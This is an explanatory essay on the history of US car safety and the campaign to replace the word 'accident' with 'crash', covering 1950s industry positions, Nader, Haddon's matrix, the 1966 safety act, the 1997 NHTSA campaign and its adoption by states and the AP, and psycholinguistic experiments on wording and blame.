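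GM's engineers objected to seat belts because they thought belts might cause injuries and doubted that the public would use them. Charles Chayne, the vice president for engineering, said that belts "just define where you will fold under pressure". The evidence for this included an experiment at Ohio State University in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped it. The dogs suffered heart damage and internal bleeding. The experiment was weak evidence about a belt across a person's hips, and Cornell's experts had found almost no injuries from belts in aircraft crashes.

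In 1955 a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the renamed NACC, considered seat belts. The committee, chaired by GM's safety engineer, concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that recommending them would be unethical until more was known. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the association never released it. The industry therefore had no single position on safety in the 1950s, although GM, its largest company, had a very firm one.

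That September Ford launched its 1956 models with a safety package called Lifeguard Design. Stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub and a mirror less likely to shed glass were standard, while seat belts and padding cost extra. Ford spent about a third of its advertising budget on safety. The saying in Detroit was that Ford sold safety and Chevrolet, GM's main brand, sold cars. Ford dropped the theme within months as Chevrolet pulled ahead.

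The sales figures give the saying little support. Ford's share of new-car registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 per cent in 1955 to 28.4 per cent in 1956, in a bad year for the industry. GM's stayed at 50.8 per cent. One Ford buyer in seven ordered belts, and the National Safety Council's magazine reported that no option in Ford's history had caught on so fast in its first year. Some people at Ford believed the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than they would otherwise have expected. But Chevrolet had just restyled its cars and Ford hardly had, so nobody can say how Ford would have done with the same cars and ordinary advertising.

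Ronan also reports that GM executives pressed their former colleagues at Ford to stop. His account rests on Nader, so it should carry less weight than the registration figures. Whatever the reason, Ford went back to selling style and speed, and Ronan thinks this delayed action on car safety by almost ten years.

### The second collision

Critics of the industry's position did not need to prove that drivers were careful. Nader set out the argument in 1958, and it runs roughly like this:

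1. Drivers will always make some mistakes. Training and policing can reduce the number but not bring it to zero.
2. Most crashes consist of two collisions. The car hits something, and then the people in it hit the inside of the car or go out through a door.
3. The second collision does most of the killing and injuring.
4. In many fatal crashes the forces are within what a human body can survive, if something holds the body in place and the surfaces around it give way.
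5. The maker decides how the doors, dashboard and steering column behave. It can therefore prevent many injuries even when the driver has caused the crash.

Nader wrote of the second collision, "There is nothing accidental about this". An engineer who designs a million cars knows that some will hit trees, even if a driver doesn't foresee hitting one on a particular night. The engineer can find out within months what the steering column will do to the driver's chest.

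The fourth step came from research on aircraft. Hugh DeHaven, who started Cornell's project, had studied people who survived falls from great heights. He found that they had landed on something that bent or crumpled, in a way that spread the force over much of the body. Cars could protect their passengers in the same way. Crashworthiness is the term for how well a vehicle protects the people inside it in a crash.

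The evidence that safer car design would save lives was much stronger than the evidence for how many it would save. For seat belts alone, estimates ranged from 5,500 lives a year, in a Cornell study, to Ford's figure of about 20,000. The director of Cornell's crash project declined to give any number.

In April 1959 two magazine articles took the argument to a wider public. Nader wrote in *The Nation* ("The Safe Car You Can't Buy") that Detroit designed cars for style, cost, performance and "calculated obsolescence", but not for safety. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had chaired New York State's traffic safety committee and later became a senator, published "Epidemic on the Highways" in *The Reporter*. Weingroff summarises Moynihan's article in detail.

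Moynihan borrowed his method from epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through a population. An epidemiologist looks at the person who falls ill, whatever carries the disease, and the surroundings. For road injuries, these were the driver, the car and the highway. He thought telling people to drive carefully was like fighting typhoid by urging each family to boil its own water. Nobody could control eighty million drivers of every temperament, but "perhaps a dozen persons" controlled the design of American cars.

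He accused the National Safety Council of a "serious disservice" by stressing individual carelessness so heavily. His committee had asked the Council in 1958 to include cars' safety features in its yearly review of traffic safety work, and the Council had refused. He also thought its figures understated the problem. The Council counted 1.4 million injuries in 1957, while the US Public Health Service, which may have defined an injury more broadly, counted nearly 5 million.

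Wetmore (2004), in *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities*, describes the dispute of the 1960s as one between "crash avoidance" and "crash-worthiness". He notes that some safety advocates wanted technology that would make up for "irresponsible" human actions. Like Curtice, they still believed that drivers could be irresponsible, but they disagreed with him about what manufacturers should do about it.

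GM's president in 1961, John Gordon, called it "defeatism" to give up on teaching drivers and concentrate on making collisions harmless. But GM's own engineers were already designing roads, though not cars, for drivers who make mistakes. At GM's proving grounds, Kenneth Stonex had cleared every fixed object within 100 feet of the pavement so that a car leaving the road would have nothing to hit. He wanted public roads built the same way. Nader commented that GM would have to pay for safer cars itself, while taxpayers would pay for safer roads.

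The National Safety Council made a better objection, which was that a seat belt protects only people who wear it, so the driver's conduct still matters. Nader himself held that a measure works best when it doesn't depend on people's repeated cooperation. Padding and door latches meet that test, but seat belts that people have to buckle don't. The case against the car's design was also mainly about people in cars. A softer dashboard would have done nothing for pedestrians, although Nader also criticised sharp bumpers and ornaments.

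### Haddon's matrix

William Haddon, a physician trained in public health, turned this way of thinking into a practical method. He disliked the word "accident" because it classifies injuries by how unexpected they seem rather than by what caused them. People are injured in a crash when energy reaches the body faster than the body can absorb it, and a designer can block or slow that energy at several points. Other specialists came to dislike the word too. The Washington Monthly noted in the early 1970s that many experts preferred "trauma" because "accident" implied that people had died of bad luck.

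Haddon's matrix, which he published around 1970, is a table with nine boxes. The rows are the time before, during and after the crash, and the columns are the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. An investigator tries to fill every box.

In a hypothetical 1957 crash, a man who has been drinking drives a friend home on a wet country road. He misses a bend at 45 miles per hour and hits a tree. The steering column crushes his chest, his friend is thrown out through a door that flies open, and both die.

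| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The driver has been drinking and takes the bend too fast | The tyres grip poorly in the wet | The bend has no warning sign, and the road surface is slick |
| During | Neither man is wearing a belt | The maker fitted no belts; the latch gives way; the steering column does not collapse | A tree stands six feet from the road, with no guardrail |
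| After | Both men are bleeding heavily | The driver's door has jammed, which slows the rescue | The nearest telephone is a mile away, and the ambulance takes forty minutes |

The police officer would correctly write down drink and speed, but those facts fill only the top left box. A campaign based on such reports would tell people not to drink and drive, which is good advice, but it would not address the other eight boxes. Changes in several of those boxes might have saved one of the men, even with the driver just as drunk. A better latch might have kept the friend in the car. Whoever maintained the road could have cut down the tree.

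The matrix gives the manufacturer a column of its own, which accounts that considered only the driver did not. It does not measure how much each factor contributed or settle who deserves blame, and the drunk driver is still at fault for the crash. The box for belts also shows how the driver's and manufacturer's roles can overlap. "Neither man is wearing a belt" suggests carelessness, but the next box shows that the car had no belts.

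### The 1966 act

By 1965 nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman who had held hearings on car design since the 1950s, got a law passed in 1964 that set safety standards, but only for cars bought by the government. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened wider hearings in March 1965, and *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November.

According to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021), Nader testified in February 1966 that even drivers who were drunk or looking out of the window needed "a second line of defense", and so did the people they might hit. In March, newspapers and magazines revealed that GM had had private detectives investigate him and ask his friends and relatives about his private life. GM's president, James Roche, apologised to him at a televised Senate hearing, and Nader's book became a bestseller.

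The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill in June by 76 votes to 0, and the House passed its version in August by 317 to 0. Car makers had wanted to set their own standards and dropped that demand only when they saw they were losing, according to Time's *Autos Set for Safety*. The trade paper *Automotive News* wrote in a headline that the law "strips auto industry of freedom". President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, together with an act on state highway safety programmes, and put Haddon in charge of carrying out both.

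The vehicle act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for every new car. Its full title still said its purpose was to reduce "accidents", and Johnson spoke of the country's "accident rate" as he signed it. Haddon's agency became NHTSA in 1970 and did not ask the public to stop using the word until 1997. By then, Congress had regulated car design for three decades without needing to replace the word.

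## The 1997 federal request to stop saying "accident", and what followed

NHTSA opened its campaign against the word "accident" on 8 June 1997, at a road safety conference in Orlando, Florida. The agency's administrator, the physician Ricardo Martinez, launched it with the Secretary of Transportation, Rodney Slater. Martinez signed a poster-sized proclamation under the slogan "Crashes Aren't Accidents", and many organisations then added their names. The agency also produced stickers, lapel pins and red plastic paper clips.

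### What the agency asked for

An Arizona website on cycling law reproduces the agency's own newsletter article about the campaign, from August 1997, in *Was that an accident, or a crash?*. Pamela Anikeeff, a behavioural scientist at NHTSA, wrote the article. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. The words people use for events affect how they think about them, and so how they behave.
2. "Accident" suggests that crashes are outside human control.
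3. Crashes are really "predictable results of specific actions" and of the laws of physics, not acts of God.
4. People who think that injuries are an unavoidable part of life won't put enough resources into preventing them.
5. Dropping the word should therefore help to prevent crashes.

William Haddon had already said much the same as step 3 when he ran federal road safety in the 1960s. The claim is also truer of totals than of single crashes. In 1997 anyone at NHTSA could have predicted that about 40,000 people would die on the roads the next year, but not which ones. The argument depends mostly on step 1, for which Anikeeff gave no evidence.

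The proclamation was meant to remove "accident" from all talk of unintentional injury, "on the highway and across the nation". The agency recommended "crash", "collision", "incident" and "injury" instead. It also banned "accident" from its own publications, speeches and dealings with the press.

Automotive News (1997) compared the ban to Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's *1984*, and listed what Martinez had renamed:

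- The Accident Investigation Division became the Crash Investigation Division.
- The Fatal Accident Reporting System, a database of fatal crashes, became the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. (The paper printed "Fatal Analysis".)
- The National Accident Sampling System, a database on crash patterns, became the National Automotive Sampling System.

Both databases kept their initials, FARS and NASS. NHTSA still uses the new name for FARS, as in the title of its *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual, 1975-2023* (2025).

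Two other Department of Transportation agencies, the Federal Highway Administration and the Research and Special Programs Administration, joined the ban. That September George Reagle, who was in charge of truck safety, wrote to newspaper editors to announce it. In *A Crash is Not an Accident*, Reagle (1997) reused most of NHTSA's text but left "incident" out of the list of substitutes. He didn't explain why. The *New York Times* style manual, quoted in a Merriam-Webster article on "accident", defines an incident as a minor happening and warns that the word seems to trivialise serious events.

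The ban never covered the whole government. The federal truck safety agency still has a form called the *Accident Register*, on which trucking companies list their crashes. Dawid (2015) pointed out in *Does it Matter if We Call Crashes 'Accidents'?* that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that investigates major transport disasters, did not join the campaign and continued to write "accident".

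### Was there an earlier request?

NHTSA's yearbooks give little support to some accounts that date the federal request to 1994. *Traffic Safety Facts 1994* (1995) has the subtitle "A Compilation of Motor Vehicle Crash Data from the Fatal Accident Reporting System", so the agency was already writing "crash" but had not yet renamed the database. *Traffic Safety Facts 1995* still uses the old name, and the new one first appears in *Traffic Safety Facts 1996*. Using "crash" in a title is also different from asking the public to stop saying "accident". People writing at the time treated the campaign as new. Davis (1998), for example, reported in the *Maine Times* that a state police spokesman was starting to "call a crash a crash".

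People outside the federal government had begun avoiding "accident" earlier. According to its own history, the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving adopted "crash" in the mid-1980s because it regarded drunk driving as a choice and a violent crime. Minnesota published its 1994 figures as "Crash Facts", although it compiled them from "accident reports". In Mother Jones' *"Crash" vs. "Accident" Doesn't Seem Like It Matters Very Much*, the journalist Kevin Drum recalled that his driving instructor had insisted on "collisions" in about 1975. The 1997 campaign was the first known federal request to the public, but the idea was already common among people who worked on road safety.

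### New York, Nevada and Tennessee

New York City's police started replacing the word "accident" in 2013, sixteen years after the federal request. In a letter to the city council on 4 March, the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, said that the word had sometimes given people the wrong impression that nobody was at fault (Webber, 2013, *NYPD language change signals increased emphasis on traffic safety*). Kelly renamed the Accident Investigation Squad the Collision Investigation Squad. Three months later, the department still used "accident" on its website and in crash reports (Streetsblog NYC, 2013, *Attention Ray Kelly*).

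The same letter contained a change that mattered more than the squad's name. Until then, when a sober driver hit a pedestrian or cyclist and stayed at the scene, the squad investigated only if the victim had died or seemed likely to die. WNYC's *NYPD* (2013) reported that from April the police also investigated crashes that left someone critically injured.

The improvement did not last. Gothamist's *Despite Vision Zero Promises, NYPD Investigates Far Fewer Crashes* reports that about five years later, the squad investigated 380 crashes in a year, down from 466 in 2013. It had 24 officers, two fewer than before. Patrol officers without forensic training handled most other crashes and filed two-page reports. Some of the fall may reflect fewer serious crashes, but the campaigners had not wanted a renamed squad with fewer investigators.

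Nevada replaced "accident" with "crash" in dozens of places in its laws from 1 January 2016. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mark Manendo, introduced it in words taken almost unchanged from the 1997 campaign. It passed the state Senate by 19 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 35 to 6, according to the Nevada Legislature's *SB188* (2015). The state's transport department expected the change to cost nothing.

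The new word didn't change what drivers had to do, either. The Nevada Legislature's *2015 Statutes of Nevada* (2015) shows "accident" struck out and replaced with "crash" in the hit-and-run clause. Both versions require drivers to stop at the scene and make failing to stop a felony.

A few months earlier, the Tennessee General Assembly had instead kept the word "accident" and defined it, in *Public Chapter No. 164*, to include any collision, regardless of how careful the drivers were or whether a crime caused it. A driver who rams someone on purpose therefore can't argue that there was no "accident" to stop for. Tennessee's change is more precise than Nevada's because it specifies which meaning of the word applies.

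By May 2016 at least 28 state transport departments had moved away from "accident", according to a count by Jeff Larason of Massachusetts that Richtel reported. Virginia's department refused, and its officials told Larason that drivers were comfortable with "accident" and might not think of a minor bump as a "crash". That worry is reasonable, because the state needs drivers to report minor bumps.

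### The Associated Press rule

Newspapers mattered more than statutes because far more people read them. Many American reporters follow the style guide of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. In 2013 an AP editor, answering a reader's question, advised against terms that might suggest a conclusion, but the guide itself still used "accident" for collisions. Transportation Alternatives, a New York group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, led the effort to change the guide.

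In April 2016 the AP announced a new entry, which CJR's *A matter of AP style* quotes. Under the entry, both "accident" and "crash" are "generally acceptable" for collisions, but "when negligence is claimed or proven, avoid accident", because some readers may take the word to exonerate the person responsible. In those cases reporters should write "crash", "collision" or something similar.

The AP rule lets reporters write "accident" until somebody alleges negligence, so the word can appear in early reports, when reporters know least. After a fatal crash, the person best placed to allege negligence may be dead. Amy Cohen, a founder of the group Families for Safe Streets, made this point to Richtel. A van had killed her twelve-year-old son in Brooklyn in 2013. "Whose story do you have at the time of the crash?" she asked. "The driver!"

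BikePortland's *Dear fellow journalists, this is why you should use #CrashNotAccident* (2016) accepts that some collisions are accidents but argues that a reporter on a breaking story can't know which. "Crash" leaves the question open, much as "homicide" does before anyone has established a murder. In Britain, the National Union of Journalists' 2023 guidelines follow this reasoning and advise reporters to avoid "accident" until the facts of a collision are known. American reporters, by contrast, use the word by default.

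The American Automobile Association, whose staff had written articles for the *Washington Star* in the 1920s, resolved in 2021 to replace "car accident" with "car crash".

### Farm injuries to children

The best recent count of the word in American news comes from farms. Benny, Hanschu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing U.S. Media's Reaction to a Suggested Terminology Shift*, searched 3,675 news reports of farm injuries from 2016 to 2023 for "accident" and related words such as "accidentally":

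| Victims | Reports | Reports with "accident" or a related word |
|---|---|---|
| Children only | 436 | 289 (66%) |
| Adults only | 3,136 | 1,666 (53%) |
| Both | 103 | 48 (47%) |

These figures show that after a quarter of a century the campaign was still far from its larger aim of removing "accident" from all talk of unintentional injury. They don't measure how reporters describe car crashes. The search would also have counted a report in which only a sheriff said "accident", so some of the 289 reporters may not have chosen the word themselves.

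Benny and colleagues suggest that reporters use "accident" more often when the victim is a child because they don't want to imply that a parent or grandparent was to blame. A reporter might choose the word out of kindness to a father who has run over his son with a tractor, for example. Reporters can do this without any company promoting the word.

The researchers also emailed the journalists behind 31 recent reports and asked if they would write "incident" in future. Of the twelve who replied, six agreed, five were noncommittal, and one objected that the event was unintentional, "which means it was accidental". The replies are weak evidence about journalists in general, because there were so few and the people most annoyed by the question were perhaps the least likely to answer it. The researchers noted a concern that "incident" is too weak a replacement.

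### What happened to road deaths

If the campaign worked as NHTSA hoped, fewer people should have died. NHTSA's counts show no simple pattern:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 41,798 | 1.7 |
| 1997 | about 42,000 | 1.6 |
| 2011 | about 32,500 | 1.1 |
| 2021 | about 43,000 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | about 39,000 | 1.2 |

US traffic deaths fell by nearly a quarter between 1997 and 2011. By 2021 they had risen above their 1997 level, and they stayed almost as high in 2022. They have fallen since but remain above the 2011 level.

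None of this can show whether the word mattered. The death rate had already fallen from about 5.5 in 1966 to 1.6 in 1997, mostly while the agency was still saying "accident". After 1997, cars became safer and more people wore seat belts. The 2008 recession reduced driving, and road deaths usually fall in recessions. The pandemic later changed who was on the roads and how fast they drove.

The timing doesn't support the campaign's case either. Deaths fell up to 2011 but mostly rose between 2013 and 2021, when New York's police, the AP, Nevada and the American Automobile Association all adopted the new vocabulary. Any effect it had on deaths was probably too small to see among much larger causes.

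Comparing states that dropped "accident" from their laws at different times would be a better test, but still a poor one, because few drivers read those laws. Few Nevada drivers, for example, have read the state's hit-and-run statute, before or after the wording changed.

### "Specific actions" and the 94 per cent figure

The campaign said crashes result from "specific actions" but didn't say whose. The phrase could cover an engineer approving a weak door latch as well as a driver getting drunk, but officials who repeated the message nearly always meant the driver. The State of Michigan told residents that crashes are "caused by inattentive drivers and driver behavior. They are NOT accidents." Zero Deaths Maryland's *Crashes Are No Accident* lists four choices, all for people in cars: wearing a seat belt, putting the phone down, keeping to a safe speed and not driving impaired. Billman (2016),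 *Why Nevada Is Changing Car "Accident" To "Crash"*, quotes Meg Ragonese, a spokeswoman for Nevada's transport department, who explained the state's new law by saying that driving drunk or distracted "is a decision".

All of this is sensible advice, but it shifts the blame from chance to the user. Manufacturers had preferred to blame the user since the 1920s, and Charles Chayne or Harlow Curtice of General Motors could have written Michigan's sentence.

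Statistics seemed to support the emphasis on drivers. In 1998 a trauma surgeon, Galen Poole, wrote to a medical journal that crashes were not accidents because 85 per cent came from driver error, 10 per cent from the road or surroundings and 5 per cent from vehicle failure. The standard figure for driver error later became 94 per cent. In 2016 Richtel wrote that vehicle malfunctions, weather and other factors caused the remaining 6 per cent or so.

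The 94 per cent figure came from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. In 94 per cent of crashes, they assigned that reason to a driver. In its summary, NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Federal officials and companies developing self-driving cars often quoted the number without the warning.

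Suppose a driver rounds a blind bend at the posted speed limit and brakes too late for a queue of stopped cars. The critical reason is the driver's failure to see the queue in time. The count leaves out the engineer who set the limit too high for the bend and the manufacturer who sold the car without automatic brakes. Counting only the last reason for each crash will nearly always pick out the driver, because the driver is the last person able to act.

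A method that allows several causes gives a different picture. In 1985 K. Rumar used British and American crash reports to sort crashes by every combination of driver, road and vehicle:

| Factors | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Driver only | 57% |
| Driver and road | 27% |
| Driver and vehicle | 6% |
| Driver, road and vehicle | 3% |
| Road only | 3% |
| Vehicle only | 2% |
| Road and vehicle | 1% |

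The rows that include drivers add up to 93 per cent, almost the same as NHTSA's figure. But roads contributed to 34 per cent of crashes and vehicles to 12 per cent, and the driver was the only factor in little more than half. The figures also cover the causes of crashes, not of injuries, and a better steering column can save a driver whose mistake was the only cause of the crash.

Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, publicly criticised the 94 per cent figure, arguing that it relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility, including the people who design roads and cars. In January 2022 the Department of Transportation stopped using the figure and removed it from its website.

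The habit outlasted the number. Antolin, Reyes and colleagues (2024) repeat the 1997 campaign's case against the word in *Crash vs. Accident*, a Nevada university newsletter partly funded by the state's traffic safety office. They then analyse about 1.4 million traffic citations and conclude that drivers need education in "making responsible choices". Police write citations for drivers' offences, so these records were very unlikely to reveal a badly designed junction or car.

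People can say "crash" without blaming the driver. The Christian Science Monitor's *A new crash program on safety* reported that Cohen welcomed the AP rule partly because it would help people see that "we can fix dangerous streets". Caroline Samponaro of Transportation Alternatives hoped that people who gave up "accident" would ask about faulty vehicles and dangerous intersections as well as erratic drivers. But the agencies that adopted "crash" mostly asked about drivers.

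A reporter can also avoid "accident" and still leave out the driver. CJR's *When covering car crashes, be careful not to blame the victim* gives the example of a man who "was struck in the parking lot". This is an agentless sentence, one that reports a harm without naming who did it. The AP rule doesn't affect it because it doesn't contain "accident".

### The case for keeping the word

Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected within weeks of the campaign's launch. He told Automotive News that an agency with time to tinker with English had far too much time. He added that if accidents never just happen, NHTSA should explain "how its own rule-making accidents occur". In the same article, the agency's spokesman, Tim Hurd, defended the ban as a way to "focus people's attention on how to avoid pain and suffering".

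Kazman's complaint about wasted time is weak, because changing a few names takes very little time. His joke is a better criticism, because an agency that tells drivers their mistakes have identifiable causes should accept the same about its own regulations. The campaign never applied its talk of "specific actions" to regulators.

Drum's objection in 2015 was more thorough. He argued that "accident" means only that nobody intended the harm. Someone who drops a plate has had an accident, even though dropping plates is common, the person is to blame, and using two hands would have prevented it. He also thought the word did no damage in practice, because officials already investigated collisions, decided who was at fault, fixed intersections and suspended licences. He would have been more worried if Americans had a history of shrugging at car crashes, but he didn't think they had.

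The campaigners' pledge included the line, "Planes don't have accidents. They crash." This is a bad example because the NTSB, which investigates plane crashes more thoroughly than almost anyone investigates car crashes, calls them accidents. The word evidently doesn't lead its investigators to stop looking for causes.

News reports offer a better reply to Drum's definition. Streetsblog USA's *Even When a Driver Intentionally Causes Mayhem, Media Call It an Accident* (2015) collected several. One newspaper headline said that a murder suspect might have tried to kill himself in a "car accident". Another report called a man who said he had seen a driver deliberately back over another car "a witness to the accident". These reporters used "accident" for any collision that involves a car, whether or not it was intended. That counts against Drum, but it is awkward for the campaigners too, because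 a word that people apply even to deliberate crashes may not suggest innocence to anyone.

Drum was too confident about investigations. Until 2013 New York's specialist squad ignored many crashes that left pedestrians badly hurt. His view of the past is closer to the truth, though incomplete. The officials and car executives of the 1950s took road deaths seriously, but they focused on the driver and neglected the design of the car.

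He also said that he still tends to say "collision" forty years after his driving lessons, and that he can't see that the choice of word makes much difference. The campaigners believed it did, but neither side cited an experiment in which people read about the same crash in different words.

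## Experiments on whether wording changes who gets blamed

The 1997 campaign depended on a belief about what people think when they hear the word "accident". A national survey had tested that belief the autumn before, and Deborah Girasek reported the results in 1999 in *How members of the public interpret the word accident*. Since then, psychologists and transport researchers have given people different descriptions of the same event and compared whom they blamed. So far, the evidence that grammar affects blame is much better than the evidence that the word "accident" does, and the facts a writer includes can affect blame more than either.

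### What people take "accident" to mean

Girasek's interviewers telephoned 943 randomly chosen American adults and told them to think of falls, drownings, fires, burns and poisonings as well as car crashes. They then asked what people usually think when they hear "accident":

| Do you usually think that what happened... | Yes |
|---|---|
| could have been prevented? | 83% |
| could have been predicted? | 25% |
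| was controlled by fate? | 26% |
| was done on purpose? | 4% |

These answers undercut most of the campaign's premise. NHTSA had argued that "accident" makes crashes seem beyond human control, but a large majority of respondents associated the word with something preventable, and only about a quarter with fate. The campaigners were right on one point, since 71 per cent thought accidents could not be predicted. Respondents associated the word most strongly with a lack of intent, which is how Kevin Drum defined it when he defended it.

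The connection between accidents and fate that the campaigners feared was more common in some groups. People with no college education were two to three times more likely to make it than people with graduate degrees, and people under 40 were about twice as likely to make it as people aged 65 or over.

The survey has two main weaknesses. The response rate was only 35 per cent, although people who refused lived in neighbourhoods much like those of people who answered. The interviewers also never asked whether anybody was at fault, which was what worried New York's police commissioner and the Associated Press about the word. Someone who says that an accident "could have been prevented" may be thinking of a careless driver, a badly designed junction or a brake that the maker knew was faulty.

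The same survey offers weak evidence that the word might matter. In *Public beliefs about the preventability of unintentional injury deaths*, Girasek reports that people thought on average that 56 per cent of "fatal accidents" were preventable, but 62 per cent of deaths in motor vehicle crashes. However, the first question covered every kind of accident and the second covered only crashes. The average for deaths from falls was 53 per cent, so the difference may have nothing to do with the word.

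A proper test changes only the word. Girasek (2023), in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?*, reviewed eleven studies from seven countries and found two in which researchers had swapped "accident" and "injury", which made no difference to how preventable people thought the events were. She concluded that the campaigners' concern was based more on conviction than on evidence.

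Girasek had described one such test in her first report, a telephone survey of 404 American parents about childhood injuries. Of these parents, 87 per cent agreed that "most accidents are preventable", and the answers did not depend on which word the interviewer used. If the researchers split the parents evenly between the two words, they could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, but probably not one of fifteen. The two tests that swapped the word are the best evidence on the effect of "accident" alone, and they count against the campaign. They measured only whether people thought the harm was preventable, though, so "accident" could still affect whom people blame.

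Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez (2014), in *Injuries are not accidents*, repeat the 1997 campaign's case against the word without testing whether it affects prevention.

Girasek also thought that a successful campaign could do harm, because people may feel less sympathy for victims they think could have prevented their own injuries. She cited studies in which people were less willing to pay for government programmes to prevent deaths that the victims could have avoided. Other studies found that people saw less need for strict regulation of hazards they thought they could control. By shifting blame from chance to the user, the campaign could therefore weaken support for regulating the product.

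### Sentences that leave out the person

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, tested grammar instead of vocabulary. They gave Stanford students one of two accounts of a small restaurant fire. In one, Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth. In the other, "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. The accounts used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, and in both, Mrs Smith was getting up from the table when the fire started.

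The students rated her blame from 1 to 7 and decided how much of the restaurant's $1,500 loss she should pay. In a second study, other students answered only the question about money. A third study used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show at which the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some readers learned that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice", and others that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore".

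| Study | Readers | Blame: person acts / agentless | Money owed: person acts / agentless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restaurant fire | 236 students | 4.83 / 4.01 out of 7 | $935 / $689 |
| 2. Restaurant fire, with a panel's verdict | 179 students | Set by the panel | $731 / $578 |
| 3. Super Bowl | 589 adults online | 38.8% / 30.5% | $88,818 / $57,989 |

In the first study, the gap in blame was 0.53 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread in people's answers. Psychologists usually call that a medium-sized effect. The gap in money was 0.52 standard deviations.

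The second study tested whether wording changes how much people charge only by changing how much they blame. The students read that an independent panel had already rated Mrs Smith's blame as low, middling or high. They still charged her $153 more when the account described her as the one who acted. The panel's rating made a much larger difference, about $550. Students charged her $974 on average when the panel put her blame high and $426 when it put her blame low. An official finding can evidently matter more than a writer's choice of verbs, at least when readers know about the finding.

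In the third study, readers divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. The agentless version lowered Timberlake's share by about eight percentage points and raised the share for chance by nine. Agentless sentences therefore shifted blame in the way campaigners feared the word "accident" would. The effect was about as large among people who had just watched a video of the event.

The wording made no difference to how much readers thought CBS, the network that broadcast the show, should pay. This suggests that naming the person who acted doesn't automatically increase the blame on a company less directly involved. But this is only one case, and the fines are a poor measure of blame. More than half of all the suggested fines were $0, probably because the question mentioned that a court had dismissed the real fine.

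Fausey and Boroditsky tested only agentless sentences in which a thing appears to act by itself ("the candle toppled"), not passive ones such as "the data was deleted". Their readers also always knew who was involved, whereas a company's statement may never mention anyone. It is also unclear whether the readers were making a mistake. Someone who reads "she toppled the candle" may reasonably take it as a hint that the writer thought Mrs Smith was clumsy, and Fausey and Boroditsky accept that readers may respond to such hints.

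### Replications and real disputes

The restaurant result has held up well in English. In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the first two studies with American adults, following a plan they had published in advance, and replicated both results. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also found an effect among American undergraduates.

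The result was much weaker in Croatian. In their first experiment, Tonković and colleagues found a smaller effect on blame and none on how much the guest should pay. In the second they found no effect at all. In a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, Posavec (2023) puts the Croatian effect on blame at 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for the Americans. Croatians may have found the restaurant story less familiar, or may not expect a guest to pay for such damage.

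Posavec then tried 13 new stories on 462 young Croatian speakers, including one in which Ana's red shirt ends up among the white laundry. Agentless wording reduced blame in only four of the stories and changed the punishment in none. Four is more than expected by chance, so the effect is probably real in Croatian too, but it depends on the story. This is a reason for caution in applying the American result to a new kind of event, because the direct replications in English all reused the same story about a fire.

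Verb phrasing also correlates with verdicts outside the laboratory. Fausey and Boroditsky counted phrases in the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913. Cases ended in a guilty verdict 77 per cent of the time when the record contained "burned it" and 57 per cent of the time when it contained "it burned". Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, found similar links in more than 22,000 accounts that people had posted online for others to judge.

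These correlations can't show that the verbs caused the verdicts. Witnesses may choose "he burned it" because they already think the man is guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this explanation, finding that people who watched an event and thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to describe it with verbs that presented the person as causing it.

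A company that avoids naming itself also takes a risk. Posavec describes a 2019 experiment by Wang and McGlone in which people read an apology that either presented the apologiser as the one who acted or did not. Those who read the direct version thought the apologiser accepted more responsibility and felt more regret, and they judged the original behaviour less harmful and less intentional. So wording that increases blame in a third party's report may reduce it in an apology.

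### Crash reports with and without context

American news reports often leave out the driver. Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues (2019), in *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting*, analysed 200 local reports from early 2018, half about pedestrians and half about cyclists. They examined 416 sentences that described a crash:

- About 35 per cent named nobody and nothing as the cause, as in "a pedestrian was hit".
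- Of the sentences that did name a cause, 74 per cent made the pedestrian or cyclist the focus, as in "a pedestrian was hit by a car".
- When a sentence mentioned a driver or a vehicle, it mentioned the vehicle 81 per cent of the time.

More than a quarter of the 200 reports did not mention the driver anywhere. "Accident" was the most common word for the event in the body of the reports, at 47 per cent, followed by "crash" at 45 per cent. About a third mentioned something the victim could have done differently, such as using a crosswalk. None quoted a planner or an engineer.

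The researchers often disagreed when they independently classified the same sentences, which makes the figure for agentless sentences less certain. They also took the first 100 suitable reports of each kind, which may not represent the whole country. They saw no sign that reporters were trying to blame victims. Reporters are short of time and copy from the police, and the police learn not to implicate drivers who face no charge.

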